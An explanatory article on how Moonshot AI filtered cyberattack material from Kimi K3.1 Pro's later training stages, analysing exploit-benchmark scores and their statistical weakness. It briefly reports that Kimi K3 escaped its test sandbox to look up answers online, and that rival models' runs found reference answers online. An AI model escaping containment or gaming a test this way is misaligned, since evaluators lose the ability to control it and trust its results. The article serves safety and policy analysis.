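# Moonshot AI's reduction of cyberattack capabilities in Kimi K3.1 Pro

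## Background: Kimi K3.1 Pro, open weights and AI-assisted hacking

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a large language model (a computer system that writes text and program code) from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. When Moonshot introduced it on 23 October 2026, the company said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training to make it less useful to hackers. On 4 November it released the model for anyone to download. On Moonshot's own test of hacking skill, the released model solved 81.0% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material left in.

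Constantin (2026) writes in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the handling of hacking skills made the release stand out, since nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. The release also came amid growing concern among governments, technology companies and security researchers that AI could make sophisticated hacking easier and cheaper, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

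### Moonshot AI and its releases

Yang Zhilin, a former Tsinghua University professor who had worked at Meta and Google, co-founded Moonshot in early 2023. The company earns money from subscriptions and from selling access to its models. Its annual recurring revenue reached $300 million in June 2026, according to the ChinaTechNews report *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) put the company's valuation in May at over $20 billion and listed Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan among its backers. By October, its valuation was around $50 billion and it was reportedly preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong in early 2027, according to *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (Kitson, 2026).

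Kimi K3, the direct predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was released on 16 July 2026 (17 July in Beijing). Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), described it as the largest open model so far but acknowledged that it still trailed the strongest American systems of the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot promised to make the model available for download by 27 July and met that date, as Lv (2026) confirmed the next day in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. In August, K3 attracted unwelcome attention because it had escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which testers run a model, during a test and looked up the answers online, according to Constantin.

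K3.1 Pro followed on 23 October (24 October in Beijing). At first people could use it only in Moonshot's own apps and through its API, a paid service that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced that the model would be available to download by 4 November. The files went up that day on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) covered the release on 5 November. For the first twelve days, every request to K3.1 Pro had passed through servers that Moonshot controlled, but people who downloaded the files could now run the model elsewhere.

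### What it means to publish weights

Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that a language model is essentially an enormous collection of numbers. These numbers are its weights, and K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion of them. To produce text, the software splits the user's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into numbers. It then combines these with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and starts again.

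Training sets the model's weights. They start out roughly random, so the model's first predictions are useless. An algorithm then goes through a huge body of text, compares each prediction with the token that came next, and shifts every weight slightly to make that token more probable. Training looks for weights w that minimize the sum of −log p(next token | preceding text, w) over all the training text. Text that the developer leaves out of that sum has no direct influence on the weights, which is why a company might expect to weaken a skill by removing data.

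The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers or a partner's, and users can only send requests and receive answers. The developer can therefore refuse a request, watch for suspicious patterns, close an account or repair a weak safeguard. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whatever limits its licence sets. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model privately and change it. AsiaOne notes that this leaves the original developer less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) adds that users can remove the model's guardrails. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, says the growing cyber skills of open models pose "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted by The Decoder.

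People often call such models "open source", but James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford University, insists in Scientific American that the two are different. An open-source model should come with enough information and code for outsiders to study how it was developed, whereas a developer can publish weights and keep the training data private. Anyone with the hardware can test what K3.1 Pro does, but outsiders cannot check from the weights alone what Moonshot removed from the training data.

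In July, three days after unveiling K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, told Scientific American that open weights let a company short of computing power use hardware that others have already paid for, since large hosting platforms can run the model for their own customers. Chan thinks US export controls on advanced chips make this strategy more attractive to Chinese developers but do not fully explain it. American companies also release open weights. Meta helped to popularise the practice with its Llama models in 2023, and OpenAI and Google now publish the weights of some models while keeping their most capable ones closed.

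All this matters more for security because open models are not far behind closed ones. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated the lag in cyber skills at four to seven months, according to Semafor.

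### How training builds a skill

Developers train a model in stages, and it can acquire a skill at any of them. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large and varied body of text. This teaches it grammar, facts and programming languages, along with much of what people have written about computer security. The result is a base model, which continues a text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions.

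Mid-training uses the same procedure on a smaller body of data. The developer chooses material, such as program code or mathematics, to strengthen particular skills before the last stage.

Post-training turns the result into a usable assistant or agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools). For Kimi K2, an earlier model, Moonshot published both a base version for researchers who wanted full control and a post-trained version for immediate use in chats and agents, according to the South China Morning Post.

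Much of post-training today consists of reinforcement learning (RL), in which the developer gives the model tasks instead of texts to imitate. Each task comes with an environment to work in and a way to check the outcome. The model makes many attempts, the successful ones earn a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the steps in them more probable. No one has to write out a solution beforehand. Programming and breaking into software both suit this method well because a developer can test automatically whether code passes its tests or an attack works.

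AI improvements increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the next edition of Bengio's review. K3.1 Pro is a clear example of this. Moonshot AI describes it as a post-trained version of K3, with far more computing power used for post-training and with joint RL across hundreds of fields of work. Moonshot's data removal also covered the later stages of training, namely the mid-training data and the RL tasks.

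### From a vulnerability to an attack

All large programs contain mistakes, most of which are only a nuisance. A vulnerability is a mistake that an attacker could use. For example, a program may accept a file without checking it properly, so that a malformed file makes the program overwrite part of its own memory.

An attacker who knows about such a flaw can't necessarily use it. Triggering it usually just crashes the software at first, which gains the attacker little. An exploit is a working program or input that uses the vulnerability to make the software do something it should not. To build one, the attacker has to turn a malfunction into a controlled effect, and modern software has several layers of protection designed to prevent this. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which means the attacker can run any code on the target, and so read its data, install other programs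 or use it to attack neighbouring machines.

Because the two ends are so far apart, testers measure how far a model gets, not just whether it "can hack". In its assessment of Kimi K3, the US standards agency NIST divides exploit development into a chain of milestones and counts how many test tasks a model carries to each one. The tasks concern V8, the component that runs the code of web pages in Google's Chrome browser, and arbitrary code execution separates the strongest models from the rest, as TechInformed reported. A model can do well early in the chain and still do poorly at the end. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a study by the security company Irregular, describes runs in which K3 did relevant research on vulnerabilities but did not get as far as a proven effect.

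Defenders need the same skill. A security team looks for flaws in its own software so that it can repair them before criminals find them. It usually finds more than it can repair at once, and a working exploit is the best evidence that a flaw is dangerous and should be repaired first. After the repair, the team can run the exploit again to see whether it still works. Anthropic gives a small number of enterprises access to Mythos 5, reportedly the most capable model for cyber tasks, so that makers of critical infrastructure can find and patch flaws, Gordon reported. Moonshot makes a similar case for open weights. According to AsiaOne, it argues that they let a wider range of defenders check their own code for flaws and repair it, even in ageing programs that people rarely examine.

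The argument is sound but incomplete, because a patch protects only those who install it, while an attacker needs just one system that nobody has updated. Criminals have also already taken an interest. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* mentions underground marketplaces that sell ready-made AI tools to people who lack the skill to mount an attack.

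Programming is hard to separate from hacking, even for a developer that tries. For example, a footnote in the K3 launch post says that when Moonshot AI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its internal coding benchmark, 10% of the tasks triggered the model's cyber guard, OpenAI's safeguard against misuse for hacking. Some of those tasks may have involved security work, or the guard may have reacted to harmless code.

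### K3.1 Pro as a programmer

K3.1 Pro performs about as well as the best closed models on some general programming benchmarks, but not all. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives coding agents realistic tasks to complete by typing commands to the computer, and grades them with strict tests written for each task. Moonshot AI reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%.

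K3.1 Pro trails both American models by a wide margin on two other coding tests, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), a report on the Chinese technology site ITHome.

| Coding benchmark | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 | 58.2 |
| SWE Marathon v1.1 | 51.7 | 46.3 | 42.5 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 75.5 | 74.2 | 74.1 |
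| Program Bench | 31.5 | 65.0 | 50.0 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 38.1 | 63.3 | 68.1 |

The narrow leads deserve some caution because the two American models' scores are labelled "with fallback", meaning a different model may have handled some of the requests. In July, Moonshot AI noted that this happened to Claude Fable 5 on 35% of the SWE Marathon tasks and may have lowered its score. Fallback could also have lowered the closed models' scores here.

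Evidence from outside the company points to a real improvement over K3, but also to a larger gap between K3.1 Pro and the top models. Agent Arena ranks models based on people's actual work with AI agents, including users' complaints and corrections and errors in the commands the agents run. After more than 17,500 sessions, K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall, 问舟 reported. Command reliability rose from 4.5% below the average model with K3 to 7.9% above it with K3.1 Pro.

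Moonshot meant to keep this strength. AsiaOne reported that the company said in its announcement that it had removed cyber-related data while retaining general coding skills. But an agent that can work through a long task, run commands reliably and correct its own errors can also use those abilities to work on an exploit. Moonshot was therefore trying to limit the model's hacking ability while training it heavily in the most closely related skills.

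## What Moonshot removed from the training data

While developing K3.1 Pro, Moonshot noticed that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as the company scaled up post-training. It traced the improvement to security content in the general mid-training data and security tasks in the RL mix. For the public release, it removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. Maier (2026) recounts this part of Moonshot's announcement in detail in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a newsletter article about the launch. Antipov (2026), in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*, an article on the Russian news site SecurityLab, describes the tasks Moonshot kept as ordinary program writing and debugging.

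### Where the skill came from

Mid-training data can affect a skill that grew during post-training, probably because RL can only reward successes that actually happen. If a model makes 16 attempts at a task and each has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999<sup>16</sup>, or about 1.6%, so RL nearly always has nothing to reward. If mid-training includes enough text about the subject to raise the success rate to 5% per attempt, the chance of at least one success becomes 1 − 0.95<sup>16</sup>, or about 56%. Security texts in mid-training can therefore give the model its first occasional successes, which RL can then reinforce.

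More RL also gave the model more practice at its other tasks. Moonshot AI wrote that it had reworked its training system, including the sandboxes and the quality checks on environments, so that adding computing power would bring predictable gains. It reported consistent gains in every domain, and hacking would have been one of those domains if the training had included security tasks.

Maier probably goes too far in writing that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose and that the ability came along with broad coding data. A security task doesn't get into an RL mix by accident, because someone has to build or buy an environment for it and a way to check for success. Moonshot may have intended the tasks as exercises for defenders, but the model still earned rewards for solving them. However, Antipov reports that Moonshot saw the skill develop even without special preparation for cyberattacks.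 That is consistent with deliberate security training if security tasks caused part of the rise and general training the rest.

It is hard to say how much of the effect came from the security texts and how much from the tasks. Moonshot compared a version trained with both against a version trained with neither. To separate their effects, it would also have needed a version trained with only the texts and another with only the tasks, and neither Maier nor Antipov mentions such a test.

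### How a developer removes data

Moonshot has not described its procedure. In the usual method, the developer first defines the unwanted category in writing, for example as "material that teaches how to attack software". Nobody can read billions of documents, so the developer scores them automatically. Counting suspicious words takes the least computation. A better method uses a small model, trained on labelled examples, to estimate the probability s(d) that each document d belongs to the category. The developer then picks a threshold t, drops every document with s(d) > t and trains on what remains. Training has to start from a version of the model that has not been trained on the dropped documents, because deleting a document does not change weights it has already helped to set.

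Items that score in the middle of the range are difficult to classify. The scores below are invented, but the items are typical of what a filter for security content has to sort.

| Item | Score | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial on sorting a list | 0.01 | keep | keep | keep |
| Fix for a memory-safety bug | 0.35 | keep | keep | drop |
| Fuzzing tool | 0.55 | keep | drop | drop |
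| Published vulnerability report | 0.75 | keep | drop | drop |
| Detailed guide to writing an exploit | 0.97 | drop | drop | drop |

A memory-safety bug lets a program read or write memory it shouldn't access. The fix is often a few added lines that check the size of an input. Programmers can learn how to write safe code from the fix, but anyone who compares the old and new versions can also see where the flaw was. A fuzzing tool feeds a program large numbers of malformed inputs and records which ones make it crash. Software companies run these tools on their own products, but attackers use them too. Users can learn from a vulnerability report which versions of a program are at risk and why they should update, but some reports are detailed enough to help attackers as well.

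At a threshold of 0.8, all three items stay in the training data, and the model can learn a good deal about vulnerabilities from them. At 0.3, the developer removes the bug fix and every similar fix in the corpus, which may make the model worse at writing safe code. Even with a more accurate scoring model, someone would have to decide how much defensive value to give up, because these items are useful for both attack and defense.

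Scoring errors come on top of that, and they add up in a large corpus. Suppose 10,000 of a million documents are unwanted, and a scoring model correctly flags 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The developer would then remove 9,500 unwanted documents and 19,800 harmless ones. About two thirds of the removed documents would be harmless, and 500 unwanted documents would remain.

RL tasks should be easier to sort because a developer has far fewer of them, and a task that rewards the model for taking over a program is easy to recognise. Moonshot kept tasks that require the model to explain why a program crashes. These are harder to classify because working back from a crash to the faulty line is everyday debugging but also the start of exploit development.

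### Why most of the skill survives

Moonshot says that general coding and long-horizon debugging "generalize to cyber tasks even after targeted data removal". Long-horizon debugging means tracking down a fault over many steps, often hundreds. The model reads unfamiliar code, proposes a cause, tests it and revises it based on the output. Developing an exploit involves much the same process and differs mainly in its goal. On Moonshot's test, the model also receives the vulnerable source code and a short hint, so it can do well without having read about the flaw.

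Irregular found something similar when it tested K3. Over long sessions, K3 was a more reliable attacker than GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model. Irregular attributed this to K3's ability to keep track of the state of the attack, read tool feedback correctly, recover from failed approaches and turn partial findings into verified results. An agent needs all of these skills to repair a large program. Filtering out security content would not remove the training that produces them, and developers of coding models would want to keep that training.

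The scores fit Moonshot's explanation. K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks on the same test, according to Constantin, so most of K3.1 Pro's improvement over K3 occurred without the removed material. But the scores would be similar if the filter had missed much of the security content, or if the model was drawing on security knowledge from pretraining. Moonshot could check whether the filter missed security content by having people read a random sample of the data it kept. A developer could test the role of pretraining by training a small model without security material at any stage.

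If the filter missed some of the material it was meant to remove, a better filter would lower later models' scores further. If the skill comes mostly from general coding ability, stricter filtering would achieve little, and each new model that programs better would also hack better, even with the same filter.

### Chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge

Filtering is more likely to work when a dangerous ability depends on particular facts. Chen, Tucker, Panickssery and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They used a scoring model to find documents with harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removed those documents from the pretraining data and trained models from scratch on the rest. They compared these models with ones trained on the unfiltered data.

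On a test of harmful knowledge, filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing alone would give 25%, so the unfiltered model scored 8.7 percentage points above chance and the filtered one 5.8, which means filtering removed a third of the measurable knowledge. The researchers found no significant loss of useful abilities. However, the unfiltered model knew little about the subject, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on a much stronger one.

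Moonshot's data removal lowered the model's exploit score by about a tenth. This result is not directly comparable to Anthropic's, because Anthropic's researchers tested knowledge and filtered pretraining data, while Moonshot tested a practical skill and filtered data from later training stages. Still, there are good reasons to expect filtering to be less effective against hacking.

Dangerous knowledge is harder to filter out for cyberattacks than for chemical or biological weapons. A general education in chemistry or biology leaves out many of the specific details that a weapon requires, so a developer can remove documents about those details and keep the textbooks. Writing an exploit mostly requires knowing how programs, operating systems and memory work, and that knowledge is spread across the manuals, source code and bug discussions that every coding model needs.

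A model with access to a computer can also rediscover by experiment what the filter removed from its training data. It can try an attack in a sandbox, see at once that it failed, and try again, thousands of times if necessary. A language model can't check an idea about a pathogen or a chemical process as quickly or easily, because somebody would have to do the work in a laboratory.

### K3's original pretraining data

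Moonshot appears to have left K3's original pretraining data unchanged. It calls K3.1 Pro "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", which rules out a new model trained from scratch on a cleaned corpus. AsiaOne reported that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from "the training corpus", which could include pretraining data, but Maier's more specific account mentions only mid-training and RL.

K3's training data may also have gone through some filtering. Moonshot AI mentioned "refined training and data recipes" when it launched K3 but said nothing about removing security content. NVIDIA, which lists K3 in its model catalogue, notes that the model card does not disclose the specific pretraining datasets or how Moonshot collected and labelled them. But most large pretraining corpora contain plenty of security writing, and without a deliberate filter K3's would too.

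The phrase "post-trained version of Kimi K3" also leaves unclear whether Moonshot repeated mid-training, which normally comes before post-training. Moonshot may have gone back to a copy of K3 saved at the end of pretraining and repeated mid-training with cleaned data. Developers keep such copies. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2, describes starting mid-training from the average of several late pretraining checkpoints. For the largest model, which has 375 billion parameters, the developers averaged four checkpoints saved 1,500 training steps apart.

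Moonshot may instead have started from a later version of K3 and added a new round of mid-training with the security content removed. K3.1 Pro would then also have inherited whatever K3 learned from security texts during K3's own mid-training, and the data removal would have kept out only new material. Moonshot's published description fits either possibility.

Even a repeated mid-training stage can bring back old data, because developers often mix in pretraining text to help the model keep its general knowledge. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a group of Japanese language models for which mid-training split the sampling weight equally between the pretraining mixture and the new corpus. Each model was trained on 1.26 trillion tokens at this stage, roughly 630 billion of them from the older mixture. If Moonshot does something similar, its filter would have to cover the reused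 text as well as the new.

K3.1 Pro probably still has much of the security knowledge that K3 picked up in pretraining. Leaving security out of later training does not delete that knowledge, though training on other subjects may weaken it. The comparison with the unfiltered checkpoint measures the effect of filtering the later stages. It can't show how much the pretraining knowledge contributes, because both versions presumably share the same pretraining. Filtering the pretraining data too might have lowered the score more, but Moonshot would have had to retrain a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from scratch. The knowledge left in the weights also affects how easily someone could restore the skill by fine-tuning.

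### What Moonshot has not disclosed

In July, Moonshot AI promised a technical report with more details on K3's architecture, training and evaluations. It introduced K3.1 Pro with a launch post instead. The post contains no information on training data, architecture changes or computing power, as Maier points out, so the account of the data removal has several gaps.

The most basic unknown is how Moonshot defined the material to be removed. Maier calls it "security-related data", which would include advice on defence. Constantin uses the narrower term "cyberattack-related material", and Antipov says that Moonshot excluded part of the material on finding vulnerabilities and on offensive operations. Moonshot would have removed both the fuzzing tool and the vulnerability report from the example above under the broadest reading, but might have kept both under the narrowest. It is also not known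 whether Moonshot used keywords, a scoring model or human reviewers, or where it set the threshold.

Moonshot also did not say how much it removed, either as a share of the mid-training tokens or as a number of RL tasks, which makes the drop of 9.5 points hard to interpret. The result suggests that further filtering at these stages would achieve little if the company removed almost all of the security content, but more filtering might help if it removed only a small part. Even a token count would be incomplete, because developers show some collections to the model more often than others, so a small set of security texts could have had more influence than its size suggests. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, for example, lists one science collection of 0.6 billion tokens with a sampling weight of 4 and another of 90.9 billion tokens with a weight of 1.

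K3.1 Pro's benchmark results also do not show whether the unfiltered checkpoint would have been even better at ordinary programming. To show this, Moonshot would have to publish coding scores for both versions. The comparison that Maier and Antipov report covers only exploit development.

Defensive work should be tested separately, because this kind of filter is most likely to do damage there. Moonshot could give the filtered and unfiltered models the same flawed programs and ask them to find the flaw, judge how serious it is and write a patch. If the filtered model did clearly worse, that would weaken Moonshot's argument that open weights help organisations secure their own software.

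Neither Maier nor Antipov says whether Moonshot also trained K3.1 Pro to refuse requests for help with attacks. Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests but leaves most of its ability in place, whereas data removal is meant to reduce the ability itself. If only the released version had been trained to refuse, some of its failures on the exploit test could have been refusals. Antipov reports that Moonshot built both versions the same way apart from the filtering, which makes that explanation less likely.

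## How Moonshot measured the effect

Moonshot used xdev-bench-hard, an unpublished internal test of exploit development, to measure the effect of the data removal. It ran the test on the released model and on the unfiltered checkpoint, which was trained with the security material left in.

### The test

The tasks use real, recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most web servers, and Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. Antipov also lists JavaScriptCore, which runs JavaScript in Apple's Safari browser; the mail server Exim; and VirGL, which gives virtual machines access to a computer's graphics hardware.

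For each task, the agent receives the source code, a short hint and the binary (the program that a computer runs). It must write an exploit that achieves arbitrary code execution. As proof, it must retrieve a control string, a piece of text placed in the isolated test environment. A script can check this string, so nobody has to judge whether an exploit nearly worked. An agent that only crashes the software fails the task.

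Maier reports that Moonshot left the software's protections on. For example, modern systems typically load parts of a program at unpredictable memory addresses and refuse to run code from memory meant for data. Many exploits that work without these protections fail on an ordinary, up-to-date machine, so leaving the protections on makes the test more realistic.

In other ways the test is easier than a real attack. The hint lets the agent skip much of the search for the flaw. The agent gets three attempts at each task, and Antipov reports no strict limits on time or the amount of text it can generate. The task ends once the exploit works, whereas an intruder still has to reach the target unnoticed and often move on to other machines. NIST tested that ability separately in its evaluation of K3, with a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Antipov warns that a score of 81% does not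 mean K3.1 Pro can break into eight out of ten randomly chosen programs.

Using recent vulnerabilities is especially important when comparing a filtered model with an unfiltered one. The training data may include articles that explain how to exploit older vulnerabilities. The unfiltered checkpoint could have learned from those articles, while the filter would have removed them from the released model's data, so the test would partly measure memory of particular solutions. Recent vulnerabilities avoid this problem only if they became public after Moonshot had collected its data, and neither Maier nor Antipov gives the dates.

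An agent with internet access could also look up a published exploit, much as K3 looked up answers during a different test in August. According to Maier, Moonshot gave a score of zero to competitors' runs that found the reference answers online on OfficeQA Pro v2, a test of financial analysis. Neither he nor Antipov mentions checking for lookups on xdev-bench-hard, though the isolated environment would have prevented them if it had no internet connection.

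### The scores

| Model | Tasks solved within three attempts | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (run by a third party) | 100% | 0% |
| K3.1 Pro, unfiltered checkpoint | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, released model | 81.0% | 19.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |

The two K3.1 Pro rows, for the unfiltered checkpoint and the released model, matter most for judging the data removal. Without the removal, the new training would have raised K3's score by about 57 points, and the removal reduced that gain by about a sixth. If Moonshot had published only the scores of K3 and the released model, readers might have concluded that the removal had failed, because the score more than doubled between them.

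Moonshot's two versions of K3.1 Pro reportedly differ only in the filtering, so comparing them is close to a controlled experiment. The other rows in the table cannot isolate the effect of the filtering. K3.1 Pro differs from DeepSeek V4.1-Flash in its data, size, design and training methods, and any of these could explain the gap between them.

Maier calls such with-and-without comparisons rare and suggests asking other developers for them. They are probably rare partly because the developer has to pay to train a large model twice from the point where the data differ. Moonshot may have avoided part of that cost, since it noticed the growing skill during development and may already have had an unfiltered version. Publishing the result can also be awkward, because it means disclosing that the company built a more dangerous model than the one it released.

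### How large the drop is

The score fell by about a tenth, and the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19.0%. Both descriptions are correct, but citing the failure rate makes the intervention sound much more effective. The released model still solved about four out of five tasks.

The scores also count a task as solved if any of the three attempts succeeds, which hides part of the difference. If a model has the same probability p of success on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, it solves a task within three attempts with probability

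S = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>3</sup>.

Solving for p gives 1 − (1 − S)<sup>1/3</sup>. For the unfiltered checkpoint this is 1 − 0.095<sup>1/3</sup>, or about 54%, and for the released model it is 1 − 0.19<sup>1/3</sup>, or about 43%. The success rate per attempt would therefore have fallen by more than a fifth.

By the same formula, the released model would solve 89% of the tasks with four attempts and 94% with five. A patient attacker would therefore need only one or two extra attempts to make up for the whole data removal.

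Both assumptions are simplifications. Some vulnerabilities are much harder to exploit than others, and a model that fails once may fail again for the same reason. In the extreme case, a model would solve some tasks on every attempt and never solve the rest. Success per attempt would then equal the published scores, 90.5% and 81.0%, and extra attempts would not help. The truth is probably between this case and the one the assumptions describe. Moonshot could resolve this by publishing each version's first-attempt success rate.

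The test may also be too easy to show the full effect, and one with only hard tasks might reveal a larger gap. GPT-5.6 Sol solved every task, and the unfiltered checkpoint came close. If both versions of K3.1 Pro solved every task that K3 could already do, a third of the test, then the unfiltered checkpoint solved about 86% of the remaining tasks and the released model about 71%, a drop of 14 points before rounding.

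### How many tasks there were

Neither Maier nor Antipov says how many tasks the test contains, but it is probably 21, because all six scores are multiples of 1/21, rounded to one decimal place. In that case, GPT-5.6 Sol would have solved all 21 tasks, the unfiltered checkpoint would have solved 19, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash would have solved 18, the released model would have solved 17, GLM-5.3 would have solved 12 and K3 would have solved seven.

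A larger multiple of 21 would also fit. If every model attempted the same tasks and each task counted as either solved or failed, only multiples of 21 among totals below 200 can produce all these percentages. But with 42 tasks, each of the five scores below 100% would have to correspond to an even number of solved tasks. If odd and even numbers were equally likely, the chance of that would be 1 in 32. The total is therefore most likely 21, though this is an inference.

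### Whether chance could explain the gap

If there were 21 tasks, the measured effect of the data removal is a difference of only two tasks. To see how much such a small test can reveal, one can treat the tasks as a random sample from a larger pool of similar vulnerabilities and estimate how often each version would succeed across that pool.

A standard way to estimate this is the Wilson interval. For x successes in n tasks, its limits are

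(x + z²/2 ± z√(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²),

where z = 1.96 gives an interval that contains the true rate about 95% of the time. For the unfiltered checkpoint (x = 19, n = 21), the interval runs from about 71% to 97%. For the released model (x = 17), it runs from about 60% to 92%. The two ranges overlap widely.

The unfiltered checkpoint failed twice and the released model four times. Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the one Moonshot observed. If the data removal had made no difference, the six failures would be spread at random over the 42 results, and they would split three and three in about 34% of cases. In the other 66%, the split would be at least as uneven as two and four. The p-value is therefore about 0.66, and researchers usually want a value below 0.05 before they rule out chance.

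Fisher's test treats the two sets of results as separate samples, although both versions worked on the same tasks. A paired test accounts for this by considering only the tasks where their results differed. The best case for Moonshot is that the released model failed the same two tasks as the unfiltered checkpoint, plus two more. The results would then differ on two tasks, both in the expected direction. If the versions were equally capable, two differences would still fall in the same direction half the time, so even this best case gives a p-value of 0.5.

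The p-value of 0.66 means that a gap of this size would be unremarkable if the two versions were equally good, not that there is a 66% probability that the data removal had no effect. The 95% interval for the change, calculated with Newcombe's method, which combines the two Wilson intervals, runs from a drop of about 32 points to a rise of about 13. The result is therefore compatible with the data removal having had no effect and with it having worked three times as well as the headline figure suggests.

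Moonshot removed tasks that had rewarded this skill, which is also good reason to expect some reduction regardless of the test results. The effect is most plausibly real but modest, though its size is very uncertain.

The same small test shows the improvement over K3 much more clearly. The released model solved ten more tasks than K3, a difference with a p-value of about 0.004 on Fisher's test. It solved one fewer task than DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which could easily be chance. The four-task gap to GPT-5.6 Sol could also be chance, with a p-value of about 0.11.

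Even with a total of 42 tasks, the p-value for the data removal would still be about 0.35. Moonshot would need a little over 200 tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop from 90.5% to 81.0%. Building that many tasks from recent vulnerabilities would take a lot of work.

Making more attempts at the existing tasks would be easier. Twenty attempts at each of the 21 tasks would give 420 results per version. If the true success rates per attempt were 54% and 43%, the difference would be about three and a half times its standard error, far too large to attribute to chance. This would show that the versions differ on those tasks, though perhaps not on other vulnerabilities.

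### Other weaknesses of the comparison

Moonshot apparently trained only one model of each kind. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the data and the attempts the model happens to make during RL, so two models trained on exactly the same data can end up with somewhat different skills. Adding test tasks would only measure the same two models more precisely. To account for this randomness, Moonshot would have to repeat the training, which is very expensive at this scale, or run the experiment several times on smaller models.

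AsiaOne describes the unfiltered checkpoint only as a "similar version", so it is also unclear how closely it matches the released model. Because the hacking skill kept rising during post-training, a checkpoint saved earlier or later would probably have scored differently. The account of the data removal also does not mention whether Moonshot replaced the removed tasks. If it did not, the released model may have had slightly less training overall, which could explain part of the drop.

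The scores for rival models are even less reliable. Franzen (2026) points out in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Moonshot's benchmark comparisons mix its own test results with scores reported elsewhere, and that the agent software and test conditions differ. This software, often called a harness, gives the model its tools and passes on their output, so it can affect the score. According to Maier, Moonshot mostly ran Kimi in the Claude Code harness at maximum reasoning effort. A rival tested in a less suitable harness, or with less time to reason, could score lower without being a weaker model.

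GPT-5.6 Sol got a perfect score, so OpenAI's cyber guard evidently did not stop it from solving any of these exploit tasks. The third party may have had special access with weaker safeguards. If so, the score would reflect what the model can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from it.

Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison because Moonshot has published neither the test nor the unfiltered checkpoint, and publishing the checkpoint would defeat the purpose of the data removal. They can download the released model and run it on other tests, such as ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 exploit-development tasks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro 64% on its Cyber Index, up from 41% for K3, Franzen reports. This supports Moonshot's account of a growing skill, but measuring how much the data removal held that skill back would require the unfiltered checkpoint.

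Moonshot's scores also apply only to the model as released. Antipov notes that Moonshot provided no independent evidence of how well the reduction would last, and that nobody yet knows how hard it would be to restore the weakened skills through further training.

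## How capable the released model remains

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, and their results are the best baseline for judging K3.1 Pro. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after K3's launch and four days before its weights came out.

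### K3's exploits in July

The institutes ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3 at the time. For exploit development, they used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. Its 41 tasks cover post-2023 vulnerabilities in Chrome's V8 component. The model receives a known vulnerability and has to get as far as it can towards a complete exploit.

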